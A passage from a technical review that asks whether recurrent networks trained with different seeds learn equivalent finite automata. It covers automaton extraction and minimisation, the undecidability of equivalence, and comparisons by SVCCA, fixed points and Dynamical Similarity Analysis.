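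Some findings about hidden states are therefore less informative than they seem. For example, a network that computes parity perfectly must have different hidden states for odd and even strings. Perfect networks can differ only in the distinctions that the task doesn't require, such as B's record of the last symbol.

### Does a matching minimal automaton tell more than accuracy?

One could argue that matching minimal automata are still much better evidence than two high scores on a test set.

 

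Equivalence between extracted automata supports the claim that the runs generalised alike, because infinitely many languages fit a finite set of training strings. Giles and colleagues' 1991 finding that many of their extracted automata reduced to the same machine was therefore a substantial result about what the networks had learned from limited data. Test scores can't provide this support, because two networks that each score 99% may make different errors, whereas an automaton predicts the output for every string. Comparing automata can also expose a fault directly, since if the minimal automata differ, the paired search gives a string to try on both networks.

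The claim that the runs agree on every string depends on the extraction being accurate. For example, a network might implement the faulty counter with 200 states. If the researcher tests L\*'s proposals only on strings of up to 100 symbols, L\* will return the correct two-state parity automaton, because the error appears only in strings with at least 200 1s. This automaton would match those extracted from the sound networks, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that all the networks agree on every string.

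Methods that read hidden states could give a warning here. On strings of up to 50 symbols, they would find a chain of 51 states that never loops back, which is unexpected because parity needs only two states. But if the researcher merged states that behave alike on the tested strings, the chain would collapse into two states and the warning would disappear. The unreduced automaton is therefore worth examining even when the only question is about behaviour.

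### What minimising removed from the Atari policies

Atari experiments by Koul and colleagues show how much an automaton can lose when it shrinks. The networks choose game actions from screen images, so Koul and colleagues extracted Moore machines, which attach an output (here an action) to each state. They compressed the hidden states into discrete codes and did the same with the images, which gave the machines a finite set of inputs.

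Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of code lengths for the game Pong. The machines had between 373 and 383 states before minimisation and three or four afterwards, and all of them scored the maximum of 21. In the three-state machine, each state stood for one action, and each image code led to the same state regardless of the current state. They concluded that the policy used no memory and mapped the current image to an action.

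Some of the same researchers later reconsidered this approach. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argued that minimisation merges states that mean different things. They showed four Pong frames that look quite different to a person but all lead to the same state of a minimal machine.

They started instead from an unminimised Pong machine with 384 states and replaced each unbranched sequence of states with a single arrow. This left one decision point, where the policy entered one of three loops each round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When they forced the machine to take the same loop every time, it still scored 21. The policy could therefore play perfectly while ignoring the screen. The same was true of the policies for all seven Atari games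 they studied.

One analysis suggests that Pong needs no memory and the other that it needs no observations. Both can be right because the games were deterministic. The policy saw nearly the same sequence of images each time, so either the current image or the position in the sequence was enough to determine the action. The three-state machine shows only that the current image was enough.

Calling the small machine equivalent to the large one is also problematic because Koul and colleagues recorded only the transitions that occurred during play. A machine with 384 states and 369 image codes, like the one Danesh and colleagues analysed, has 141,696 possible transitions, and a nearly fixed sequence of play probably covers very few of them. Two states can therefore merge just because the policy never encountered the input that would distinguish them. The Myhill–Nerode guarantee of a unique minimal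 automaton doesn't apply to incomplete machines, which can have several different smallest versions.

The results for Lunar Lander, a partly random landing task, suggest that this matters. After minimisation, the score fell from 204.9 to 147 with one pair of code lengths and from 180.4 to 165 with another. Chance may account for some of the drop, but a fully equivalent machine would choose the same actions and have the same expected score.

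Unminimised machines also have problems. For the game Boxing, Koul and colleagues obtained between 1,173 and 2,621 states from one network, depending on the code lengths, while the minimised machines always had 13 or 14 states. As with the Tomita languages, many of the extra distinctions must come from the codes. Danesh and colleagues also judged by eye whether frames had different meanings, which is a weak test of what a network represents. Their evidence for a decision point in Pong is more convincing because they changed the machine at that point and measured the effect on its score.

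### Networks that predict probabilities

Many recurrent networks output a probability for each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting. The natural extension of the Nerode relation groups two pasts together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) calls these groups causal states. The causal states and their transitions form the ε-machine, which corresponds to the minimal automaton.

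A source that always produces a 0 after a 1, and produces 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 0, has two causal states, because only the last symbol affects the future. A network that tracked the last two symbols would have three states (00, 01 and 10) and would predict equally well, but separating 00 from 10 would be redundant.

Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory that a set of states uses by its entropy, which they call statistical complexity:

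$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of being in state i. The source is in the "last symbol 0" state two-thirds of the time, so its causal states use about 0.92 bits. The three states of the larger network are equally likely and use about 1.58 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no set of states can predict as well as the causal states while using less memory, and that any set that predicts equally well must refine them.

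The refinement result applies only to pasts with nonzero probability. The example source never produces 11, so two perfect predictors may treat strings containing 11 completely differently. Likewise, two trained networks that predict equally well on ordinary data may still behave differently on sequences that the source never produces.

In practice, a network's probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so the researcher has to allow some tolerance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L\* to treat two predictions as equal if the probabilities for each symbol differ by at most t. They compared predictions for the next symbol rather than probabilities of whole strings, because long strings all have probabilities close to zero and would look alike.

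Like closeness between hidden vectors, equality within a tolerance isn't transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.50 counts as equal to 0.58, and 0.58 to 0.66, but 0.50 doesn't count as equal to 0.66. The definition allows grouping either the first two or the last two, so there is no unique minimal automaton. The same network can give different automata depending on how the algorithm forms its groups, and two networks with nearly identical predictions can give automata that don't match.

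Weiss and colleagues' 2019 algorithm requires any two members of a group to be within t of each other, and splits groups further until each symbol leads from one group to only one group. The resulting automaton is valid but not unique. Rounding probabilities to fixed intervals would make equality transitive, but it would separate close values such as 0.499 and 0.501 if a boundary fell between them.

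### Comparing networks directly

No algorithm can decide in general whether two recurrent networks are equivalent, so the simpler approach of comparing them without extraction is not always possible. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves this for simple networks with unlimited precision and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Deterministic automata with probabilities, however, can be tested for equivalence in time that grows only with the cube of their total number of states.

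Their proof relies on the halting problem, the fact that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it eventually stops. They build a network that simulates a program while reading a string of a's. As long as the program runs, the network gives probability ½ to another a and ½ to the end of the string. If the program stops, the probability of the end briefly rises to about 0.73. A second network always gives ½ to each. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no algorithm can always find the smallest equivalent network.

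Replacing one network with an automaton doesn't make equivalence decidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network matches a probabilistic automaton, even one with a single state. Checking agreement up to a given length is possible but can take time that grows exponentially with the number of digits in the length. This result is not a serious obstacle when the limit is a few hundred symbols, but the number of strings to check may be.

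Approximate comparison is more tractable in principle. Suppose the network and the automaton each assign probabilities that add up to 1 over all finite strings, and we want to know whether any string's two probabilities differ by more than c. An algorithm can check strings one by one until the remaining probability in both is below c, since no later string can then differ by that much. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that a version with a length limit is still NP-hard, even for networks with limited precision, so no known method is fast in every case. However, the network in their proof is trivial and has no useful memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths at once, so we can infer little from the result about the deterministic automata that researchers usually extract.

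Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many possible hidden states, and equivalence is decidable in principle. But a network with 100 units of 32 bits each has up to $2^{3200}$ states, or about $10^{963}$, which makes the m + n − 2 limit useless in practice. These results are also worst-case results about specially constructed networks, and a trained network whose hidden states form a few tight clusters may be much easier to analyse. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether an algorithm can decide whether a network trained on a regular language has learned a regular language.

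## How much extracted automata vary with the seed, the architecture and the method

Two training runs can yield different automata because the networks differ or because extraction gives different results for similar networks. Extraction can also return the same automaton for networks that behave differently. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and use small networks trained on the Tomita languages, though the argument behind them is older.

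### Kolen's objection

Kolen warned in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that hidden states that start close together may later move far apart, so a single cluster can mix states with different futures. The paper illustrates this with small deterministic systems.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. The output is A if the number is below one third, C if it is above two thirds, and B in between. Starting from 0.100 and 0.101, the rule gives the same outputs for seven steps. At the eighth step the numbers are 0.600 and 0.856, and the outputs are B and C. An observer who had put both starting numbers in one state would think the machine behaves randomly, although the rule is deterministic. The gap between the numbers doubles at every step, so making the states half as wide delays the conflict by only one step.

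Kolen found the same behaviour in a network with three recurrent units, whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. A thousand starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01, first gave conflicting outputs at the seventh step. By the fiftieth step, they had spread across the whole region the network's hidden states occupy.

The second argument concerns measurement. In the example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right or the left. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length. No finite automaton can describe the pooled records of wheels that turn at many different speeds, because recognising them requires comparing two counts of any size. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, describing the records requires a still more powerful kind of machine, although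 the wheels haven't changed. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines whether a system is equivalent to a finite automaton.

These examples show what can happen, but not that it happens in trained networks. Kolen wrote down the weights of the three-unit network rather than training it, and the network receives no input. The wheel argument also depends on the pooling, because a single wheel produces at most three kinds of r-and-l sequence, which a finite automaton can describe.

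### The reply of 2017

Wang and colleagues replied with experiments in 2017. They trained second-order networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols from each Tomita language and used k-means to extract automata. They varied the number of hidden units, the training time, the initial hidden state and the number of clusters, K.

For the main test, they trained ten networks per language, each with its own random initial hidden state, and extracted an automaton from each network for every K from 3 to 15, giving 130 automata per language. An automaton counted as correct if it classified every test string correctly. The success rate averaged 75%, ranging from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1.

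Much of the failure came from the choice of K. Languages 3 and 7 need at least five states, so the extractions with K = 3 and K = 4, 20 of the 130, were bound to fail whatever the networks had learned. Below K = 8, accuracy was poor for most languages and varied widely. With larger K, accuracy rose and varied less, whatever the initial hidden state. The choice of K also mattered less for larger networks. For language 3, networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct automaton for most values of K, while small ones did so for only a few.

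Wang and colleagues presented the insensitivity to the initial hidden state as an answer to Kolen, but it answers him only indirectly. They tested whether networks that start from different hidden states can all learn usable clusters, whereas Kolen asked whether nearby hidden states drift apart once a network is running. Still, if the states had scattered as Kolen's did, automata built from them probably would not have classified every test string correctly.

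Kolen feared that small differences in the hidden state would grow. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this directly in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. They trained networks to track the order of three objects as an input sequence rearranges them, a task with six states. They then added noise to the hidden state at step 20 and compared the disturbed network with an undisturbed copy reading the same input. In simple tanh networks, the difference had shrunk to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000.

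But one of their other trained networks, whose gates depended only on the current input symbol, did amplify errors. By step 500 the median difference had grown by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{11}$. The network still gave the right state at least 90% of the time at that length, because its representations of different states had also moved further apart. Fixed clusters would probably describe such a network badly, so Kolen's objection holds to some extent for some architectures but fails for others.

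### Correct automata from faulty networks

The 2017 experiments on training time raise a more serious problem for comparing runs. Wang and colleagues trained seven networks on language 3 for different numbers of passes through the data, extracted an automaton from each, and tested each network and its automaton on random strings of 200 symbols.

| Passes | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Extracted automaton, length 200 |
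|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 20 | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 30 | 99% | 51% | 100% |
| 40 | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 86% | 100% |

All seven extracted automata were correct, even though most of the networks were not. On language 4, after 40 or more passes, the networks classified every short string correctly but fewer than 1% of the long ones, while the automata classified all the long strings correctly. Nearly every random string of 200 symbols contains 000 and is therefore outside the language, so these networks must have accepted almost every long string.

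Wang and colleagues saw this result as good news, since a researcher could use the automaton in place of the network. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to learn the language, but the result is a serious problem for finding out whether two networks compute the same thing. Clustering keeps only the most frequent transitions, so it can remove the errors that distinguish one run from another. A comparison of these seven automata would have found perfect agreement, even though the networks themselves disagree.

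Extraction didn't always produce the correct automaton before the network classified all the test strings correctly. For language 5, both happened only after 800 passes. Until then, the network's accuracy fluctuated between 29% and 63%.

### Does the architecture matter?

The architecture seems to matter a good deal, at least when the extraction method is k-means. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the 130 extractions per language on five architectures with roughly equal numbers of weights. These were Elman networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and multiplicative-integration networks, which approximate the second-order design with less computation. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training strings.

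Every architecture could produce correct automata on the easier languages, but only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks ever did so on languages 5 and 6. The researchers were surprised that the LSTMs and GRUs failed, and suggested that the gates might recognise states that are not separated in space, which k-means would miss.

If this is right, the extraction method caused the failure. Weiss and colleagues provide some support, having used L\* to recover the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages from GRUs, though their GRUs were larger. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) provides more. It compared the hidden states of trained networks with the states of the true automaton and found that, in most cases, a piecewise linear boundary could separate the hidden states by automaton state. But one automaton state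 could contain several clusters, and a single cluster could cover parts of two automaton states, so accuracy depended heavily on the clustering method and its settings.

The networks themselves may also be part of the problem. For languages 5 and 6, the training set held only 36.7% of the available strings, and perfect accuracy on those doesn't show that an LSTM had learned the rest. For the LSTM, a third possible cause is that the clustering used only the hidden vector and left out the memory cell, which is also part of the state.

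The 2018 comparison also shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure of agreement. For language 2, automata from Elman networks averaged close to 100% accuracy, but only about 10% of them were correct.

### Ten seeds, four architectures and two methods

The largest experiment is more recent. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, trained 3,600 networks with ten seeds for each setting. They used four architectures (LSTM, GRU, second-order and multiplicative-integration) and five sizes of hidden state. The tasks were the seven Tomita languages and four Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of 2, 3, 6 or 8 types. They trained 2,200 of the networks normally and stopped the other 1,400, all on Tomita languages, once accuracy on validation strings passed 85%. (Their methods section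 gives a total of 3,200, which fits a count of two Dyck languages instead of four.)

They used clustering to extract five automata with increasing numbers of states from each network, and kept the one that scored best on the validation strings. They also extracted one from each network with L\*. The networks were small, with 21 to 3,126 weights for the Tomita tasks.

Two of the Tomita results show where the variation occurs. The middle column below gives the standard deviation of the networks' own accuracy on language 6 across ten seeds. The last column gives the number of states in the largest automaton that L\* returned for language 5, whose true automaton has four.

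| Architecture | Spread in network accuracy, language 6 | Largest L\* automaton, language 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 0 points | over 200 states |
| LSTM | 15.81 points | over 200 states |
| GRU | 23.85 points | over 200 states |
| Multiplicative-integration | 26.35 points | about 150 states |

The spread in scores on language 6 comes from the networks, since it was present before extraction. Each seed probably scored either 100% or 50%. Nine seeds at 100% and one at 50%, or the reverse, have a standard deviation of exactly 15.81 points, and five of each have exactly 26.35. If so, each LSTM seed either learned the language or did no better than guessing.

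The state counts for language 5 are harder to interpret. Clustering gave fewer than ten states for most seeds, and Dave and colleagues took the contrast as evidence that L\* is unstable. There is a good case for the opposite reading, because L\* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it. A network that yields 200 states therefore isn't computing language 5 exactly, and no ten-state automaton can match its outputs on every string. The smaller automaton may well be closer to the target language, but it describes the network less accurately.

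They scored each automaton by its accuracy on the language, not its agreement with the network, and used the same measure to choose among the clustering automata. This adds to the problem because an automaton scores higher when it corrects the network's mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to the networks they stopped early, none of which exceeded 90% accuracy. L\* gave no valid automaton for LSTMs and GRUs on languages 3 and 7, and its results varied widely on languages 5 and 6, while clustering gave more consistent results. A network that is wrong a tenth of the time may have a very irregular language of its own, which L\* is designed to reproduce.

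Some of the variation in automata extracted with L\* must come from the method rather than the networks, because Dave and colleagues observed that its results depended heavily on the initial counterexamples, particularly for the Dyck languages. On those languages, the accuracy of L\* automata from GRUs and multiplicative-integration networks often varied by 16 to 22 points across seeds, compared with 5 to 15 points for clustering. Some L\* automata from LSTMs and GRUs did worse than guessing. Automata from second-order networks varied by only 0.5 to 3 points with either method, even though GRUs were the more accurate networks on these tasks. Some of this spread may arise because a finite automaton can handle nested brackets only up to some depth, and that depth may differ between automata from equally accurate networks.

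In this study, "stability" means a small standard deviation in test accuracy across seeds. Ten automata with equal accuracy would have a deviation of zero even if they made different mistakes. Dave and colleagues did not test whether the ten automata from ten seeds were equivalent to one another, though the paired search described earlier would have settled this quickly for automata of this size. The experiment therefore measures how reliably each combination of architecture and method gives an accurate automaton, but provides little evidence on whether different seeds give the same one.

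### Training on after accuracy reaches 100%

The extracted automaton also depends on how long the network is trained. Merrill and Tsilivis kept training simple recurrent networks after they reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings, which took only a pass or two through the training data. For language 6, they compared one network after 2 passes and after 20. Its accuracy was perfect both times, but extracting a correct automaton required far fewer strings after 20 passes.

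Merrill and Tsilivis also counted states before minimisation. For languages 1 to 6, the number tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp rises. The network apparently lost distinctions that the task didn't need, which they call implicit merging. They tentatively suggest that this happens because the weights keep growing, which brings the network closer to having only finitely many hidden states.

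*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect with clustering. After long training, extraction was stable in 8 of 10 cases for second-order networks, 6 of 10 for LSTMs and 5 of 10 for simple networks. When training stopped after five consecutive passes at 100% validation accuracy, the LSTMs fell to 4 of 10 and the simple networks to 3 of 10. Second-order networks still gave automata, but with far more states, and minimising them didn't always produce the minimal automaton. These figures partly measure speed, because Mali and colleagues counted extractions that took over 1,500 seconds as unstable.

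Stopping training as soon as accuracy is perfect can make runs look more different than they might later become, because two runs could have different redundant states that further training might remove. A fair comparison therefore needs runs trained for a similar time after reaching perfect accuracy, or several checkpoints from each run.

Merrill and Tsilivis also provide a rare measurement of extraction noise alone. On language 7, they ran extraction five times on the same trained network, changing only the strings used, and succeeded three times. The same results from five training runs with one extraction each would naturally suggest that two of the networks had failed to learn the language.

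### Newer recurrent models

Many recent recurrent models, including state-space models, update the hidden state linearly once the input symbol is fixed, which makes them efficient to train in parallel. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extracted automata from such models across several seeds and compared the results, so the evidence on extraction is mostly about older architectures. Three papers from 2026 report how much accuracy varies between seeds on tasks with a known automaton, but they do not measure the automata the networks learn.

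*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) introduces a state-space model with complex-valued hidden states and tests it with five seeds. On parity strings of 64 symbols, one variant of the model scored about 73% with four of the seeds and 100% with the fifth, so the average of about 78% matches none of the runs. On counting modulo 3, three of the five seeds found an exact solution. Simple recurrent networks in the same experiments hardly varied between seeds.

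Chung and colleagues found a similar contrast. They trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols and measured the longest sequence on which accuracy stayed at 90% or above. Their simple tanh networks reached the maximum of 1,000 symbols with all three seeds on every task. A state-space model called AUSSM also reached 1,000 on parity with its best seed, but its mean was 533 with a standard deviation of 451, which is consistent with the three seeds reaching 1,000, 500 and 100 symbols.

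Chung and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If an update is linear in the hidden state, up to an added constant, and preserves every state of the automaton exactly, it can't shrink errors in the directions that separate those states. Trained models are never exact, so small errors tend to build up until the states become confused with one another. How long this takes depends on small imperfections in the weights, which can differ from seed to seed.

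*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) shows that a trained network can fail on long sequences even though it contains the right state-tracking mechanism. For each input symbol, the model applies a series of reflections to its hidden vector and then adds a vector that depends on the symbol. Howe trained it on sequences of 32 symbols, with five seeds per setting. One task was to track the position of one of five objects as they were shuffled. Accuracy was perfect at position 32 but only 20% at position 512, which is no better than guessing. When Howe removed the added vector from the trained networks, without retraining, median accuracy at position 512 rose to 99%, and all five seeds exceeded 90%.

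L\*, which relies only on outputs, would have missed this. The repair also depended on a hyperparameter, the number of reflections in the model. On parity, it worked for all five seeds when the model had the minimum number needed for the task, but for only one or two when it had more.

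## Why equally accurate runs can have different activations

Researchers can also compare the hidden states of two training runs directly, without extracting automata. Equally accurate runs almost always have different hidden states. Some of the differences are trivial, such as the order of the hidden units, while others mean that the networks compute different things.

### Reordering the hidden units

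Suppose a simple network has the update $h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + V x_t)$ and the output $y_t = W h_t$. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a vector in a different order, and let $P^\top$ be the matrix that restores the original order. A second network has the weights

$$U' = P U P^\top, \qquad V' = P V, \qquad W' = W P^\top.$$

If its hidden state starts as a reordered copy of the first network's, so that $h'_{t-1} = P h_{t-1}$, it remains one:

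$$h'_t = \tanh(P U P^\top P h_{t-1} + P V x_t) = \tanh(P(U h_{t-1} + V x_t)) = P h_t.$$

The last step works because tanh acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before or after applying it gives the same result. The output is $W P^\top P h_t = W h_t$, the same as the original network's. The two networks therefore have different activations but give the same outputs on every string.

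In the hypothetical parity network with clusters A to D, swapping the two hidden units moves A from about (0.9, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.9) and C from (−0.9, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.9). If the four clusters are equally common, the first units of the original and swapped networks are uncorrelated. Each string still leads to the same cluster as before, so the state partition and the automaton are the same.

Tanh networks have a second symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a unit's activation and of every weight that connects it to anything else leaves the outputs unchanged.

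Unit order doesn't explain all the differences between runs. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measure the distance between two tables of recurrent weights under the best possible reordering:

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_{P} \lVert W_1 - P^\top W_2 P \rVert_F,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance between a network and a reordered copy of itself came out as zero, but the distances between independently trained networks did not. However, this measure makes no allowance for sign reversals, so two tanh networks that compute exactly the same function can still be far apart.

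### Geometry and dynamics

Networks can also differ in geometry or in dynamics. Geometry is where the hidden states for a set of strings lie relative to one another, and dynamics is how the network moves from each hidden state to the next. An automaton's states have names but no positions, so an automaton describes only a network's dynamics and outputs.

Networks with different dynamics can produce similar activations. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues compared three kinds of noisy network that use evidence to make a choice. The first kind moves towards one of two stable states, the second can hold any position along a line, and the third drifts back to a single stable state. With specially chosen inputs, all three followed the same average paths. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, could not distinguish them, although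 they would respond differently to the same small disturbance.

Renaming the states of an automaton has a counterpart for continuous systems, called topological conjugacy. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, explain it as a one-to-one matching of states under which two update rules agree. If φ matches each state of the first system to a state of the second, then updating and then matching gives the same result as matching and then updating:

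$$\varphi(f(h)) = g(\varphi(h)).$$

A recurrent network has a different update for each input symbol, so a fair comparison of two networks would need a single matching φ that works for every symbol and preserves the outputs. For finite automata, this means the unreduced automata are identical, which is the strictest level of agreement described earlier. For whole networks, the requirement is stricter still because φ has to match every hidden state, not just the clusters.

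### Comparing geometry with SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is a common measure of geometry. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the hidden states, and does the following:

1. In each network, keep only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, typically enough to account for about 95% of the variance.
2. Choose one direction in each network so that the positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible.
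3. Find further pairs of directions in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until one network has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations.

The second and third steps are canonical correlation analysis (CCA). An average correlation of 1 means that, within the directions kept, a linear transformation turns one network's hidden states into the other's. Reordering units, reversing signs, rotating or stretching therefore doesn't change the CCA score. A related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is unaffected by rotation and overall scaling but does change with uneven stretching.

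SVCCA also doesn't depend on the order of the recorded states, so shuffling them in the same way for both networks doesn't change the score.

SVCCA's first step discards low-variance directions as noise, but these might include directions that strongly influence the output. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied networks that store a number and reproduce it after a delay. In networks optimised to use very little activity, the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output.

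### Fixed points and the flip-flop task

Fixed-point analysis describes dynamics instead. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays at some constant value $x^*$. To find fixed points, a computer starts from many hidden states and adjusts each one until it hardly differs from its successor. Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly:

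$$h_t \approx h^* + J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*).$$

The matrix $J$ gives the effect of a small change in each activation on each activation one step later. Its eigenvalues show whether a small displacement shrinks (absolute value below 1) or grows (above 1). A fixed point is stable if displacements shrink in every direction, and a saddle if they shrink in some directions and grow in others.

The N-bit flip-flop task connects fixed points with automata. The network has N input channels, each usually carrying 0 but occasionally a pulse of +1 or −1, and it must keep reporting the most recent pulse on each channel. Once every channel has had its first pulse, the correct automaton has $2^N$ states, one for each combination of remembered values. With three channels, it has eight states, and a pulse of −1 on the second channel takes the state (+1, +1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1).

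A network can store each combination as a stable fixed point, so that its hidden state stays in place until a pulse pushes it towards another. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) shows that very few neurons are enough. With k neurons, a network can have up to $3^k$ fixed points, of which $2^k$ are stable. For k = 3, that means eight stable points, 18 saddles, and one point that repels in every direction. These correspond to a cube's eight corners, its 12 edges and six faces, and its centre.

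### Universal fixed points, individual geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, measured both geometry and fixed points in a very large set of networks. They used three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, covering:

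- four architectures (simple recurrent network, LSTM, GRU and a simpler gated network called the UGRNN);
- two activation functions, tanh and ReLU;
- three sizes, with 64, 128 or 256 units;
- four strengths of a penalty on large weights;
- 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations.

As measured by SVCCA, the geometry of the networks' hidden states differed systematically by architecture and activation function on all three tasks. The fixed points varied much less. On the flip-flop task, the hidden states of every architecture roughly traced out a cube. A representative network had a stable fixed point at each corner and saddle points that directed activity between the corners.

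To compare these layouts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network into a graph. They started the network 100 times very close to each fixed point, recorded where it ended up, and weighted each arrow between fixed points by the proportion of starts that led from one to the other. The graphs were very similar across architectures. The similarity was also fairly clear for sine waves, where each frequency had one fixed point at the centre of a loop. It was weaker for the adding task, where the layouts still grouped by activation function.

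On the adding task, SVCCA similarity could be higher between an untrained network and a trained one than between two trained networks with different activation functions. A high SVCCA score therefore doesn't show that both networks can do the task.

We can learn less about finite automata from this than it may seem, because the task forces part of the result. Any accurate network has to give the eight combinations different hidden states, just as it must for odd and even strings in parity. But the task doesn't force each combination to have only one stable point. A network could have had 16 stable points, two for each combination, and these would have been redundant states. Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, but these were fewer than 10% of the total. Redundant stable points therefore seem to be rare on this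 task.

Their graphs are also not automata, because they omit the transitions that pulses cause. They describe only what happens without pulses, when a network at a stable point stays there. A researcher could add the transitions by starting the network at each stable point, applying each possible pulse and waiting for the activity to settle. Accurate networks would have to make the same transitions for the pulses used in training, but might make different ones for unusual pulses, such as two in quick succession.

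A network can also represent an automaton state as an oscillation instead of a fixed point. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a similar memory task in which a network held the "off" state either at a fixed point or as a continuing oscillation. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some training runs produced networks that stored information in the timing of an oscillation. A researcher who looked only for stable fixed points would miss these oscillating states, even though the networks could still implement the same automaton.

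### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Fixed-point analysis requires access to the network's update function, and in the form above it can compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points. Ostrow and colleagues designed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to work from recorded activity alone. It has three steps:

1. Combine each recorded hidden state with several earlier ones into one long vector. The extra history helps a linear rule capture nonlinear behaviour.
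2. For each network, fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next such vector from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

The formula for the last step is

$$d(A_X, A_Y) = \min_{C \in O(n)} \lVert A_X - C A_Y C^{-1} \rVert_F,$$

where $O(n)$ is the set of all rotations and reflections in n dimensions. The matrix $C$ appears on both sides because $A_Y$ is a rule for moving points rather than a set of points. To apply it in rotated coordinates, one has to rotate back, apply the rule and rotate forward again.

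Suppose, for example, that $A_X$ shrinks one direction by a factor of 0.5 and another by 0.9. If $A_Y$ does the same with the directions swapped, the distance is zero, because a rotation can align the two. If $A_Y$ instead shrinks both directions by 0.5, the distance is 0.4, and no rotation can remove it.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks trained on the 3-bit flip-flop, with various seeds, learning rates, architectures and activation functions. Procrustes analysis separated the networks by architecture, as SVCCA had done for Maheswaranathan and colleagues. DSA gave distances close to zero and did not separate the architectures. But it easily separated the three kinds of decision-making network that had the same average paths.

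DSA ignores the position and orientation of the hidden states, but it isn't a reliable test of whether two systems are the same up to a relabelling of their states. Godara and colleagues applied a smooth nonlinear change of coordinates to a simple system that contracts towards a point. The dynamics were the same, yet the DSA distance (scaled for matrix size) rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. With their own method, which searches only for genuine relabellings, the distance stayed below about 0.08, though they had told it which family to search.

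The opposite error, in which different systems appear equivalent, is also possible. Suppose a system's states are endless sequences of two symbols, and each update shifts the sequence by one place. A second system does the same with three symbols. Godara and colleagues point out that the exact linear descriptions of the two systems match perfectly under a generalised rotation. But the first system has two states that never change (all 0s and all 1s) and the second has three, so no relabelling of states can make the systems the same.

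A more serious problem for automata is that, as *InputDSA* notes, DSA does not account for how inputs affect the dynamics, so two similar systems may look different just because they received different inputs. Using the same inputs for both networks avoids this error, but DSA still fits one matrix to the dynamics under all symbols, whereas an automaton has separate transitions for each symbol. A small DSA distance is therefore not direct evidence that each symbol has the same effect in both networks.

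### What made runs more or less alike

Huang and colleagues used DSA to study what makes independently trained networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 simple tanh networks, with 50 seeds for each of 68 conditions. The tasks were the flip-flop, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training each network shortly after its error fell below a threshold set for its task, so that networks trained on the same task performed about equally well.

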